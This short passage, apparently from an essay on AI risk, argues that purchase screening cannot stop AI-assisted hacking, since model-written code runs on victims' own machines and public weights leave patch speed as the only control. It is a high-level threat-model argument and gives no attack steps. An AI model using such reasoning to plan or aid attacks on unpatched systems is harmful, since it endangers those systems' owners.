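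Screening purchases does not prevent hacking, because an attacker needs no special material. The model writes code, which runs on computers the victim has already connected to the internet. If the weights are public and the model runs on a few ordinary servers, the only remaining control is how quickly victims patch their software.
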